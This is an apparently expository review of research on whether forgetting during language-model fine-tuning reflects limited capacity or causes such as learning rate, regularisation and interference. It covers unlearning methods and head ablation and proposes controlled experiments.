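Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, reran experiments that other researchers had used to argue that ordinary fine-tuning causes severe forgetting. They changed only the learning rate and the batch size (the number of examples the model sees before each update). The table includes GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that has the model write several answers and strengthens the better ones. IFEval tests how well a model follows precise instructions, and the last column shows the average change over five other abilities, including mathematics and refusing harmful requests.

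| Model and target | Training | Target gain | Change in other abilities |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Llama 8B, MMLU | Aggressive | 9.3 | −33.0 |
| | Milder | 12.1 | +0.6 |
| | GRPO | 12.0 | −1.2 |
| Llama 8B, IFEval | Aggressive | 22.6 | −25.9 |
| | Milder | 18.2 | −1.6 |
| | GRPO | 21.4 | −2.0 |
| Llama 1B, MMLU | Aggressive | 4.3 | −24.0 |
| | Milder | 6.2 | −2.7 |
| | GRPO | 8.7 | −0.1 |
| Llama 1B, IFEval | Aggressive | 26.3 | −20.8 |
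| | Milder | 24.6 | −3.9 |
| | GRPO | 21.6 | −0.3 |

In the first case, milder training produced a larger gain and no loss, so the gain had not required the 33-point loss. For the 8-billion-parameter model on IFEval, milder training reduced the target gain by 4 points and the loss by 24. GRPO then recovered most of those 4 points with almost no additional loss, so even the milder run had not reached the limit of what the model could do.

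In a fifth comparison, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model learned to use software tools. The more aggressive setting scored 67.4 on the target test, compared with 66.3 for the milder one, but its average on other abilities was 54.3, compared with 63.5. The target test has only 97 questions, so the difference in target scores is about one question. A developer who chose the model with the higher target score would have ended up with an average about 9 points lower on other abilities.

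The bar exam for American lawyers was harder to learn without a loss in general ability. Joshi and colleagues trained Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion parameters on it. They varied the learning rate and batch size and chose the setting with the highest sum of target and general scores. They also tried self-distillation, in which the model writes its own answer and learns from the predictions of a copy that can see the example answer.

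| Model | Method | Bar exam gain | Loss in other abilities |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 7B | Ordinary fine-tuning | 23.3 | 9.9 |
| 7B | Self-distillation | 26.7 | 5.4 |
| 14B | Ordinary fine-tuning | 19.9 | 5.3 |
| 14B | Self-distillation | 24.6 | 3.0 |

When the researchers limited the 7B model's loss in other abilities to 2 points, its bar exam gain fell to 7.3 points with ordinary fine-tuning and 8.6 with self-distillation. So the trade-off remained after a careful search for better settings, and it was milder in the larger model. Both observations fit a shortage of capacity. But the larger model also started with a higher bar exam score and gained less, so it may have needed to change less.

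The training set had only 1,501 questions with explanations, so a shortage of storage is unlikely here. Storing all of that text letter by letter would probably take well under 1% of the 14 billion bits that a 7B model can store by the lower estimate. Self-distillation also roughly halved the loss at the same model size while increasing the gain, so at least about half of the loss was avoidable.

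Longer training might also help, but there is little evidence for this. On a different target, chemistry questions, Joshi and colleagues added a third pass through the data at low learning rates. Scores improved slightly but did not match those from higher rates. If the number of steps needed is inversely proportional to the learning rate, as in Marek and colleagues' small models, a rate five times lower would need ten passes to match two at the higher rate, far more than the three that Joshi and colleagues tried.

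### Losses that rise and fall together

If mathematics displaced trivia, trivia ability should fall more than abilities not involved in the exchange. Joshi and colleagues looked for such patterns in nine groups of abilities, including programming, general knowledge, common sense and refusing harmful requests. They compared how these abilities changed across all the settings they had tried on the chemistry questions. Most of the changes were strongly correlated, so a setting that harmed one ability usually harmed the others.

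The correlations were strong enough that three groups could often replace all nine. Of the 84 possible sets of three, 23 led to exactly the same choice of settings for chemistry as all nine did. The researchers picked one of these 23 (general knowledge, mathematics and refusals), and it also led to the same choices as all nine for tool use and the bar exam.

Correlated losses suggest a common cause, such as overly large training steps. They are evidence against one particular ability having made room for another, but they don't rule out a general shortage of capacity, which could also weaken every ability at once. The correlation also depends on which settings the researchers compared. If one setting damages every ability and another damages none, the abilities will appear to move together even if two of them also trade off on a smaller scale.

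The gap between free-form and multiple-choice results is stronger evidence against a shortage of storage. At the highest learning rate, the 7B model's average on tests that require free-form writing fell by 20 to 49 points, depending on the target and the method, while its average on multiple-choice tests fell by only 3 to 8. In the aggressive tool-use run, the IFEval score dropped from 73.3 to 40.1, but the score for academic knowledge (MMLU) only went from 71.8 to 70.5. If new material had pushed out old facts, the MMLU score should have fallen more. The pattern looks more like a change in how the model writes, although multiple-choice tests may also be easier to pass with damaged knowledge.

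Joshi and colleagues also found no noticeable difference in how far the weights moved between the runs that caused severe forgetting and those that didn't. The forgetting apparently depended more on which changes the training made than on how large they were.

### Why larger models may lose less

A loss that shrinks with model size suggests limited capacity, but models of different sizes usually differ in other ways too. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) fine-tuned 14 models, from 135 million to 14 billion parameters, to predict people's choices in 160 psychology experiments. They note that this training measurably weakens abilities far removed from the training data. If the larger models lost less arithmetic ability, for example, that alone would not show that they had more spare capacity.

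The experiment doesn't rule out other explanations. All 14 models used the same learning rate, which may suit some sizes better than others. The larger models also predicted people's choices better before fine-tuning, so they had less to learn and may have lost less for that reason alone. Training reduced the prediction loss of the smallest Qwen model (0.6B parameters) by 0.203 and that of the 14B model by 0.138.

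The number of weights added in fine-tuning limited performance on the target task more than model size did. Oh and Gobet used LoRA and varied how many weights it added. The 0.6B model with the most added weights predicted choices in the trained experiments slightly better than the 14B model with the fewest, with a loss of 0.513 against 0.516. The small model evidently had room for the task but needed more added weights to learn it well.

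### Many languages in one model

Researchers often invoke capacity to explain why a multilingual model of fixed size tends to get worse at each language as its developers add more. *The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization* (Rahbar, 2026) reports this decline in a model with only 1.49 million parameters that turns informal spellings such as "tmrw" into standard ones. The score is the share of necessary corrections that the model makes, after subtracting any errors it introduces. Averaged over ten of the twelve languages tested, the score was 0.312 when the model learned one language, 0.316 with two and 0.191 with all twelve. The score for English fell from 0.384 to 0.088.

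Rahbar repeated the experiment with the total amount of data fixed, to rule out an effect of data quantity. The decline from the peak became steeper, 52% instead of 40%, which Rahbar takes as evidence that the languages compete for capacity in one small model. But with the total fixed, each language gets less data as the number of languages rises, which could make the decline steeper even in a model with spare capacity.

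The amount of training is also a problem in the main experiment. Each run had at most 8,000 training steps of 256 tokens, or about 2 million tokens in total. The English-only model could go through its data up to 58 times, while the twelve-language model could go through its combined data of about 288,000 tokens at most 7 times. English may have got worse in the twelve-language model because it was trained on English much less. Rahbar acknowledges that the design does not separate fewer parameters per language, less training and interference, and uses "capacity" for all three together. Giving the twelve-language model more steps and testing a larger model would help to tell them apart.

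Spanish and Italian behaved differently. They scored below zero in every run, meaning the model introduced more errors than it fixed, but they did better when trained with other languages than alone. They had the fewest examples of words that needed correcting, so Rahbar suggests that the model had too little evidence to learn from.

In *Capacity Constraints and the Multilingual Penalty for Lexical Disambiguation*, Trott and Rivière (2026) compared 4 multilingual models with 20 that had learned only English or only Spanish, to find out what the multilingual models lack. They tested the models on words used in different senses, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb", and measured how well the models' internal representations matched human judgements of how related the meanings were. The multilingual models did worse than single-language models of similar size.

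In a statistical model, three measurements together accounted for this penalty: how widely a language model's internal representations spread out in different directions, how strongly the ambiguous word drew through attention on the word that settled its meaning, and how many pieces the ambiguous word was split into. With all three included, knowing whether a language model was multilingual no longer improved the prediction.

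This evidence for a capacity limit is weaker than it sounds. The study is correlational, and one result contradicted the hypothesis, since stronger attention to the helpful word was associated with worse performance. How words are split depends on a vocabulary that developers fix before training, so forgetting another language would not free any of that vocabulary. Both multilingual studies also compare separately trained models, and neither tests whether one model can improve at a language by losing another.

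### A theory that assumes a full budget

*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) gives the most explicit theory of reallocation. It represents each task as a table of how strongly the tokens at different positions in an answer depend on one another. Computer code, for example, has strong dependencies between nearby positions, while in a poem an early word can constrain a much later one. The theory splits these dependencies into basic patterns and assumes that a model has a fixed capacity for representing them. In this theory, fine-tuning on one task shifts capacity towards that task's patterns, and other tasks suffer if they relied on the patterns that lost capacity.

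The predicted loss depends on the alignment *ρ* between the two tasks' tables, which is 1 if they have the same pattern and 0 if they have nothing in common:

loss on another task ∝ √(1 − *ρ*²)

The square root is 0.14 when *ρ* = 0.99, 0.44 when *ρ* = 0.9, and 0.87 when *ρ* = 0.5. By this formula, even fairly similar tasks should suffer considerably.

The theory assumes a fixed budget, so it isn't evidence that models reallocate one. It also assumes that rarer patterns use more of the budget and that their strength declines according to a power law. Majumdar supports other parts of the theory with benchmark scores and measurements of text, but neither involves fine-tuning a model.

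Joshi and colleagues' results are hard to reconcile with the formula. The alignment between MMLU and the other abilities was the same in both of their 8B Llama runs, yet one run lost 33 points and the other lost nothing. The learning rate could enter through the constant of proportionality, but then most of the variation would come from something the theory leaves out. The formula also does not account for content. Questions about Austrian and French rivers have almost identical answer patterns, so it predicts almost no loss between them, although the facts could still compete for storage.

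### What would show that capacity binds

A convincing test would try to remove the loss in every other way first. In this invented example, a smaller and a larger model both start with 70 on trivia and 40 on mathematics, and both end with 60 on mathematics. The table shows the best trivia score that developers can preserve:

| Training | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original settings | 30 | 41 |
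| Best learning rate and batch size | 52 | 64 |
| Replay added | 60 | 70 |
| Five times as many steps added | 61 | 70 |

In the smaller model, better training prevents 31 of the 40 points of loss. The smaller model still loses the other 9 points with tuned learning rates, replay and longer training, but the larger model doesn't. Limited capacity would be a good explanation for those 9 points. If the larger model's score had also stopped at 61, interference or a flaw shared by all the training methods would be more likely.

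The comparison is only fair if the models differ in little besides size. Each needs its own search for the best learning rate, the same amount of training on each task and the same share of trainable weights. Equal starting scores are harder to arrange, because a larger model trained on the same text will usually start better. Developers can give it less text, as Marek and colleagues in effect did, but then the difference in training length might explain the result. Running the comparison once with equal starting scores and once with equal text would show whether the conclusion depends on that choice.

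The bar exam results meet part of this standard, since the loss persisted across 21 combinations of learning rate and batch size and was smaller in the 14B model. The next step would be to add replay to that experiment. If the 7B model then kept its other abilities and still gained 23 points, that would show its capacity had not run out.

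## Forgetting on purpose to learn better, and the case against the capacity explanation

Most research on fine-tuning treats forgetting as damage, but some training methods cause it deliberately because the model then learns something else better. Freed capacity could explain the improvement, but the experiments behind these methods, some of them on image classifiers, give more support to other explanations.

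### Resetting part of a network and training it again

Zhou, Vani and colleagues (2022), in *Fortuitous Forgetting in Connectionist Networks*, describe a family of methods they call forget-and-relearn, in which training alternates between two stages. The forgetting stage changes the weights so that accuracy on the training data falls but stays above chance, so the network keeps part of what it learned. The relearning stage trains it on the same data again. They hypothesize that this strengthens features (the patterns a network detects) that stay useful after every forgetting stage.

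Their own method resets the later layers of an image classifier to random values at the start of each round. They chose those layers because earlier work had linked them to difficult examples, which networks often memorise. These are accuracies on two small collections of images:

| Training | Flowers | Dogs |
|---|---:|---:|
| One short run | 51.0 | 63.6 |
| Ten more rounds, no resets | 66.9 | 66.2 |
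| Ten more rounds, resetting a fixed subset of weights | 63.3 | 63.9 |
| Ten more rounds, resetting the later layers | 70.9 | 68.5 |

On flowers, resetting the later layers accounts for only 4 of the 20 points gained over the short run. Equally long training without resets gains the other 16. Knowledge evolution, in the third row, did worse than equally long training without resets, although its inventors had reported a benefit. After the first few rounds, its resets hardly lowered training accuracy, so the network had little to relearn. Zhou and colleagues found no significant gain from their own method on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two larger image collections.

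The benefit of resetting later layers seems to come from early layers learning features that work under varied conditions, not from free space in the reset layers. Zhou and colleagues reset the later layers and froze all but the final output layer at their random values. The frozen layers could not store anything new, yet retraining the early layers still improved test accuracy significantly. Freezing the early layers and retraining only the later ones brought no significant improvement. Results were also much worse when every round used the same random values instead of new ones.

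Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Language Plasticity via Pretraining with Active Forgetting*, applied a similar idea to the language model RoBERTa. During its original training, they regularly reset its embedding layer, the table that turns each token into a list of numbers. A model needs a new table for a new language. The models trained with resets adapted to new languages faster and did better when there was little text to learn from, particularly in languages distant from English. They compare this to meta-learning, or learning how to learn, because the resets give the rest of the model repeated practice at working with a new table. *Improving Cross Lingual Transfer by Pretraining with Active Forgetting*, by Aggarwal, Sathe and Sitaram, reports that the method also helps decoder-only models, the kind behind most chatbots. Freed capacity is an unlikely explanation for these gains,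 since training refills the embedding layer after each reset.

A model may be able to become better at learning without losing any particular ability. The Kempner Institute's *Training Language Models That Can Continue to Learn* reports that models adapt better to later training if their original training used stronger weight decay, which pulls the weights slightly towards zero at every step.

### The claim that unlearning makes room

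*Lifting Data-Tracing Machine Unlearning to Knowledge-Tracing for Foundation Models* supports its capacity claim mainly by analogy with human memory, which has limited resources and discards details that are no longer useful.

The paper's experiment removed certain dog breeds from CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The researchers' own method cut accuracy on those breeds from 93.4% to 2.0%, and accuracy on the other breeds fell from 65.6% to 54.6%. The researchers didn't teach CLIP anything new afterwards, so the experiment can't show whether the removal freed capacity for new learning.

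Deliberate forgetting can also help when the model unlearns part of the fine-tuning data rather than an old ability. In *Forgetting*, Taheri, Taban and colleagues (2025) sort the tokens in that data into those that improve performance and those that are uninformative or misleading. They train the model towards the first group and away from the second, and report better results across several models and benchmarks. They attribute the gains to the quality of the data.

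### Learning With Forgetting, step by step

The experiments in *Graceful Forgetting in Generative Language Models* are closer to the running example of trivia and mathematics. Their method, Learning With Forgetting (LWF), fine-tunes a model on a target task while making it unlearn material from another task.

To get examples of what the model knows about the task it should forget, LWF gives the base model questions from that task and collects its answers, since developers rarely have access to a model's original training data. These answers can be wrong. Even after ordinary fine-tuning, the main model in the study solved only about 20% of the mathematics problems, so when mathematics was the task to forget, many of the solutions it unlearned were probably wrong.

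Next, LWF gives each answer a score, which the researchers call forgetting confidence. They fine-tune a copy of the model on the target task to see where its weights end up. For each self-generated text *x*, they then calculate

score(*x*) = ½ × sum over all weights *i* of *F*(*i*) × [*w*(base, *i*) − *α* × *g*(*x*, *i*) − *w*(target, *i*)]²

Here *g*(*x*, *i*) is the gradient, the direction in which changing weight *i* would make the text less probable. The first two terms in the brackets give the base model's weight after one small training step of size *α* on the text. The last term is the same weight in the copy trained on the target task. *F*(*i*) is the weight's Fisher information, an estimate of how sensitive the target task is to changes in that weight. A high score means that learning the text would leave important weights far from their values in the trained copy.

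Suppose a model has only two weights, both 0 in the base model and 1 in the copy, with Fisher information of 10 and 1. A text that would move the first weight to −0.1 scores ½ × (10 × 1.1² + 1 × 1²) = 6.55. A text that would move the second weight to −0.1 scores 5.61, and one that would move the first weight to +0.1, towards the target, scores 4.55. LWF would unlearn the first text before the others. The formula measures conflict with the target task, not how much storage a text occupies, so it fits the interference account better than the capacity account.

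Finally, LWF fine-tunes the base model on the target task and unlearns one high-scoring text after every seven target examples. For each group of eight, training minimises

sum of the losses on the seven target examples − *β* × loss on the text to unlearn

The minus sign makes the unlearned text less probable. The researchers set *β* to 0.05 or 0.1, so each unlearned text has much less weight than a target example.

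### Gains of one or two points

The researchers tested LWF on Llama-3.2-1B with five tasks. In the "mixed" setting, which they recommend, the texts to unlearn come from all four of the other tasks:

| Target task | Plain fine-tuning | LWF, mixed | Gain in points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mathematics word problems (GSM8K) | 19.71 | 21.08 | 1.37 |
| Elementary science | 42.98 | 45.36 | 2.38 |
| Judging sentiment | 49.55 | 50.59 | 1.04 |
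| Dental knowledge | 36.87 | 37.41 | 0.54 |
| Psychology | 46.42 | 50.10 | 3.68 |
| Average | 39.12 | 40.91 | 1.79 |

The paper reports most gains as percentages of the plain score, which makes them look larger. The best result on GSM8K, from unlearning dental texts alone, is listed as +10.40%, which is a rise of about two points from a plain score of 19.71. The difference between the percentage and the rise in points is even larger in an experiment on mathematics problems in Italian, where a 25% gain took the score from 6.7 to 8.3.

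Unlearning sometimes hurt the target task. Unlearning elementary science lowered performance on dental knowledge by 4.53%, or 1.7 points, and unlearning psychology lowered it by 4.10%, or 1.5 points. The researchers think this was because few of the available texts had high scores. In a separate translation test, the changes were negligible, at most about 0.1 points on BLEU, a standard 100-point measure of translation quality.

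The paper doesn't give the sizes of its tests, but its percentages fit 1,319 questions for GSM8K, 926 for elementary science, 2,210 for sentiment, 1,318 for dental knowledge and 545 for psychology. If these sizes are right, the best GSM8K result amounts to 27 more correct answers, and the average gain of 1.8 points has a 95% interval of about plus or minus 1.9 points when the models' answers are treated as independent. A paired analysis would probably narrow this interval, perhaps enough to exclude zero. Neither interval would account for variation between training runs, and the paper reports no repeated runs with different seeds.

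The mixed setting provides better evidence of a real effect because its gains were consistent. It improved all five tasks in each of the three models, Llama-3.2-1B, Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. These fifteen gains would be surprising if LWF did nothing, although the Qwen gains averaged only 0.5 points. But they don't show that the benefit came from losing the other abilities.

### What the models forgot

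The researchers did measure forgetting, and in about half of the pairings, accuracy on the task to forget was nearly 100% lower than after plain fine-tuning. Lost knowledge alone can't explain such a fall, because the elementary science questions have eight options, and a model that knew nothing but still chose an option would get about 12.5% right.

Some of the loss came from a change in answer format. When the target was GSM8K, models often stopped choosing an option in multiple-choice tests. One model coherently explained the bone around a tooth, then gave its answer as "(6 - 2 - 2) = 2". The researchers call this superficial forgetting. They didn't test whether the lost abilities could be restored, so the knowledge may still have been in the weights, in which case the capacity storing it was never freed.

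LWF also unlearned very little text relative to the model's capacity. GSM8K has 7,473 training problems, so unlearning one text for every seven problems means about 1,070 texts of at most 256 tokens each. Even at 17 bits per token, enough to specify any token in Llama's vocabulary, these texts contain less than 5 million bits, while a model of this size can store 2 billion or more. Unlearning them affected whole tasks, so it could have removed more than the texts themselves, but the paper doesn't measure how much storage became available.

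If forgetting freed capacity for new learning, larger losses should tend to come with larger gains. The paper shows no such pattern. Losses were often smaller in pairings that involved dental knowledge or psychology, yet unlearning dental texts gave the best GSM8K score.

The paper has no sham control, in which the model would unlearn unrelated text. The closest comparison is unlearning the texts with the lowest scores, which gave smaller average gains and more erratic results. This suggests that the choice of text matters. But the low-scoring texts came from the same tasks, so unlearning them could also remove the abilities in question.

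Another comparison kept the seven-to-one ratio but unlearned the texts at random moments. All five gains on GSM8K turned into losses of 1.0 to 1.7 points. If the gains came from freed space, irregular timing should have made little difference. For psychology in the mixed setting, however, random timing gave a larger gain than regular timing, 4.4 points instead of 3.7. Without repeated runs, we can't tell how much of these differences is due to timing and how much to chance.

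The researchers also tried unlearning everything before fine-tuning, which is the simplest way to free capacity. This lowered the target score in 14 of 25 cases. In the worst case, the elementary science score fell from 43.0% to 11.2%. They attribute the drops to damage to basic knowledge that the target task needed. That explanation is plausible, so this result does not cleanly test the capacity account either.

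### Regularisation, learning rate and selection

Unlearning may help because it acts as regularisation, which is anything in training that keeps a model from fitting its training examples too closely. Zaidi, Berariu and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Re-initialization Work?*, trained over 15,000 image classifiers to find out when resetting weights helps. Their main method, Shrink & Perturb, periodically multiplies all the weights by 0.4 and adds a small amount of fresh random values. These are accuracies on CIFAR-10:

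| Other regularisation | No resets | Shrink & Perturb |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 83.8 | 88.8 |
| Altered copies of the images | 92.5 | 93.1 |
| Also a falling learning rate | 92.8 | 94.1 |
| Also weight decay | 95.0 | 94.7 |

The resets added 5 points when there was no other regularisation, but nothing when there was plenty. They should have freed the same amount of capacity in both cases, so the benefit looks like regularisation that standard methods can also provide. However, when many training labels were wrong, resets helped even alongside those methods. This fits an earlier observation by Zhou and colleagues that disturbing a network's weights harms its memory of mislabelled examples more than of correctly labelled ones.

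The evidence on regularisation for LWF is mixed. The researchers adapted two regularisation methods from other kinds of models, and both did slightly worse on average than plain fine-tuning. They did not report tuning ordinary options such as the strength of weight decay. Results from image classifiers trained from scratch also may not fully apply to a language model that sees its fine-tuning data only once.

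A changed effective learning rate could have similar effects. Zaidi and colleagues found that, without other regularisation, the best learning rate with resets was on average a tenth of the best rate without them, so comparing the two at a single rate could favour either one. The LWF experiments used one learning rate throughout. Unlearning also adds about a seventh more training steps and changes the size of the other steps, because the training algorithm adjusts each step based on recent gradients. A fair comparison would require tuning the learning rate separately with and without unlearning.

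*Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) finds that an intermediate amount of forgetting can make learning most efficient. The learning rate could produce this pattern even if forgetting frees no capacity for new learning. Very small steps make learning slow, and the large steps that cause heavy forgetting can also disrupt the new learning.

Selection among runs can inflate the gains too. The researchers chose between two values of *β* depending on the task to forget, and they don't describe a separate set of questions for choosing it. If they chose by test score, LWF's scores would be biased upward. If equally good settings have scores that vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point, the better of two runs will score about 0.6 points above the true average, and the best of five about 1.2 points above it. The 2-point gain on GSM8K is the best of five results, which average only 1.05.

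### Deleting parts of a model without retraining it

The remaining alternative explanation is that forgetting removes interference, and there is direct evidence that deletion can help in this way. In *Can Capability Enhancement Be Localized?*, Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026) looked for attention heads whose removal makes a language model better at a task. Attention heads are the components that pass information between positions in a text. They removed a head by setting its output to zero and left all the other weights unchanged.

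They first removed each head on its own and measured the effect on a set of practice questions. They then took the ten most promising heads, tried every combination of up to three, and kept the best one. Only after fixing this choice did they test it on new questions:

| Model | Arithmetic | Choosing a continuation (HellaSwag) | Programming (MBPP) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SmolLM3-3B | 70.4 → 83.5 | 75.8 → 77.1 | 50.4 → 52.0 |
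| Qwen2.5-3B | 89.5 → 90.9 | 75.0 → 76.7 | 60.4 → 62.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 68.0 → 74.3 | 71.6 → 73.8 | 47.8 → 53.0 |

The largest gain, 13.1 points, came from removing at most three of SmolLM3's 576 heads. The arithmetic test had 1,000 questions, so chance in the choice of questions is very unlikely to explain the gain. Some of the smaller gains are less certain. The 1.6-point gain in programming, for example, is eight problems out of 500.

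Reallocation can't explain these gains. Nothing was retrained, so no freed weights could gain a new function, and the model had fewer working parts than before. Interference is the natural explanation, although the experiment doesn't show whether the removed heads had worsened the calculation itself or only the way the model gave its answer.

Nguyen and colleagues also prove that such heads can arise in a model whose training succeeded. Their example is a small attention model with three heads and two tasks. In task A, the inputs are *U* and *V*, and the right answer is *bV*, so the model should ignore *U*. In task B, the inputs are *U* and *W*, and the right answer is *aU* + *cW*. The model must use the same coefficient for *U* in both tasks. With *w* as that coefficient, and the coefficients for *V* and *W* already correct, the average squared errors are

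error on A = *w*²

error on B = (*w* − *a*)²

The best compromise is *w* = *a*/2. If *a* = 2, then *w* = 1 and the error is 1 on both tasks. Removing the part of the model that carries *U* changes *w* to 0, so the error on A falls to 0 and the error on B rises to 4.

One theorem shows that training from small random starting weights concentrates each of the three inputs almost entirely in one head, which is equally likely to be any of the heads. The head carrying *U* therefore has a 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9 chance of carrying neither *V* nor *W*. A second theorem shows that, when this happens, deleting that head removes nearly all the error on A and roughly quadruples the error on B.

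Adding heads would not resolve the conflict, because the model sums all their contributions to *U* into one coefficient. A more flexible model might resolve it by detecting which task it was doing. The limit is on how the model can use its input, not on how many facts it can store. Nguyen and colleagues stress that their theorems describe one possible mechanism and don't establish that it caused the gains in the real language models.

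### Published criticism and the authors' own limits

Few publications criticise the capacity claim directly. The closest is a survey, *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026), which discusses LWF among the methods that use unlearning to help a model learn. It lists "Benefit misattributed to removal" as the characteristic failure of studies with this aim. It recommends giving the comparison model the same training budget and exposure to data, and testing the target task, the retained abilities and the suppression separately.

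The survey also discusses whether selective weakening might work as regularisation. It cites studies in which models got better at mathematics even though training rewarded random or incorrect answers, so a gain may not come from what the training was meant to teach. The survey notes that those studies didn't test unlearning. Its criticism is therefore that controls are missing, and it includes no experiment showing that the LWF gains have another cause.

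There seems to be no published reply from the LWF researchers, but their original paper already concedes much of this. It describes the chosen texts as only potentially in conflict with the target task, calls the score a heuristic, and says that how different kinds of knowledge interact remains hard to uncover. The paper claims that forgetting can improve fine-tuning. It mentions limited capacity as a motivation but doesn't claim to have shown that it was the cause.

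The researchers asked whether a larger model, with more room for conflicting knowledge, would benefit less. They report that the relative improvement was generally smaller in Llama3-8B and attribute this partly to its higher starting scores. But the average gain in points was no smaller in the mixed setting, at 2.0 for the 8B model and 1.8 for the 1B model. This is weak evidence against the capacity account, which predicts a smaller benefit in a model with more room. The two models differ in more than size, and each result comes from a single run.

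*Lifting Data-Tracing Machine Unlearning to Knowledge-Tracing for Foundation Models* raises an objection to its own proposal. The objection is that larger models and better hardware might let developers keep adding knowledge without any unlearning. The paper calls this a "wild alternative view" but gives no evidence against it.

### An experiment that could detect reallocation

The survey's demand for matched controls leads to a design with four versions of the tuned model. In this invented example, all four start from a base model that scores 40 on mathematics and 70 on trivia:

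| Training | Mathematics | Trivia |
|---|---:|---:|
| Plain fine-tuning | 60 | 68 |
| Fine-tuning with trivia suppressed | 64 | 30 |
| Fine-tuning with a sham | 63 | 67 |
| Trivia suppressed, then added back | 64 | 66 |

The sham yields three of the four points gained in mathematics without removing trivia, so those three must come from something else, such as regularisation or a changed learning rate. With only the first two versions, all four points would appear to come from losing trivia. Adding trivia back removes none of the gain, so the final model has room for both abilities. The one point specific to losing trivia could be due to chance, or the loss could have helped during training without being necessary afterwards.

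In the sham version of a method like LWF, the model would unlearn the same number of texts at the same points in training, but the texts would cover a subject unrelated to trivia and mathematics. Researchers would adjust *β* so that the weights move about as far as in the real intervention. Shuffled words would be a poor choice, because the model already assigns them low probability and unlearning them may disturb it in a different way. The plain version needs the same number of training steps as the others, and each version needs its own search for the best learning rate.

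A single run of each version could not distinguish a score of 64 from one of 63. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 1 point, detecting a 1-point difference with 80% power takes about 16 runs of each version. If they vary as much as in Kirouane and Petrocheilos's three Greek runs, it takes about 300 runs of each, so it is better to look for reallocation where the expected effect is large.

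Researchers would then repeat all four versions with models of different sizes. The accounts make different predictions:

| Account | Suppression compared with the sham | Adding trivia back | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regularisation or learning rate | No better | Gain survives | No clear prediction |
| Removed interference | Better | Gain shrinks | Advantage may persist |
| Reallocated storage | Better | Gain shrinks | Advantage disappears |

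If suppression beats the sham by 5 points in a small model and by 1 point in a large one, capacity might explain the 4-point difference. Estimating that difference takes twice as many runs of each version as estimating an equally large effect in one model, because it combines the uncertainty of four averages instead of two. To separate the last two accounts, researchers could also silence trivia in the plainly tuned model, as Nguyen and colleagues did with attention heads, and check whether performance improves immediately, as only the interference account predicts.

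### Where reallocation is most plausible

Reallocation is most plausible in the kind of model that Marek and colleagues studied, which is so small and trained on so much text that it has to forget some old material to absorb the new. The rival explanations don't rule out reallocation there, because a better learning rate or more regularisation can bring a model up to its trade-off frontier but not beyond it.

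In a full model, the developer can influence only which knowledge is lost. Deliberate unlearning could direct the loss towards something nobody needs, such as the details of discontinued products, and spare more useful knowledge. This would be a benefit even if the model forgot just as much overall.

The method would have to erase enough old material to free a useful amount of storage, since suppressing it frees none. Marek and colleagues removed no English before teaching their models Spanish, so they did not test this.

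Their set-up would suit such an experiment. Researchers could take two small models of the same size, one trained briefly and the other for a very long time, erase the same part of each model's English, and then teach both Spanish. A sham copy of each model would instead undergo an equally large disturbance that left its English intact. If capacity is reallocated, erasing English should help with Spanish more than the sham does, but only in the model trained for longer, and reteaching that model the erased English should make its Spanish worse.
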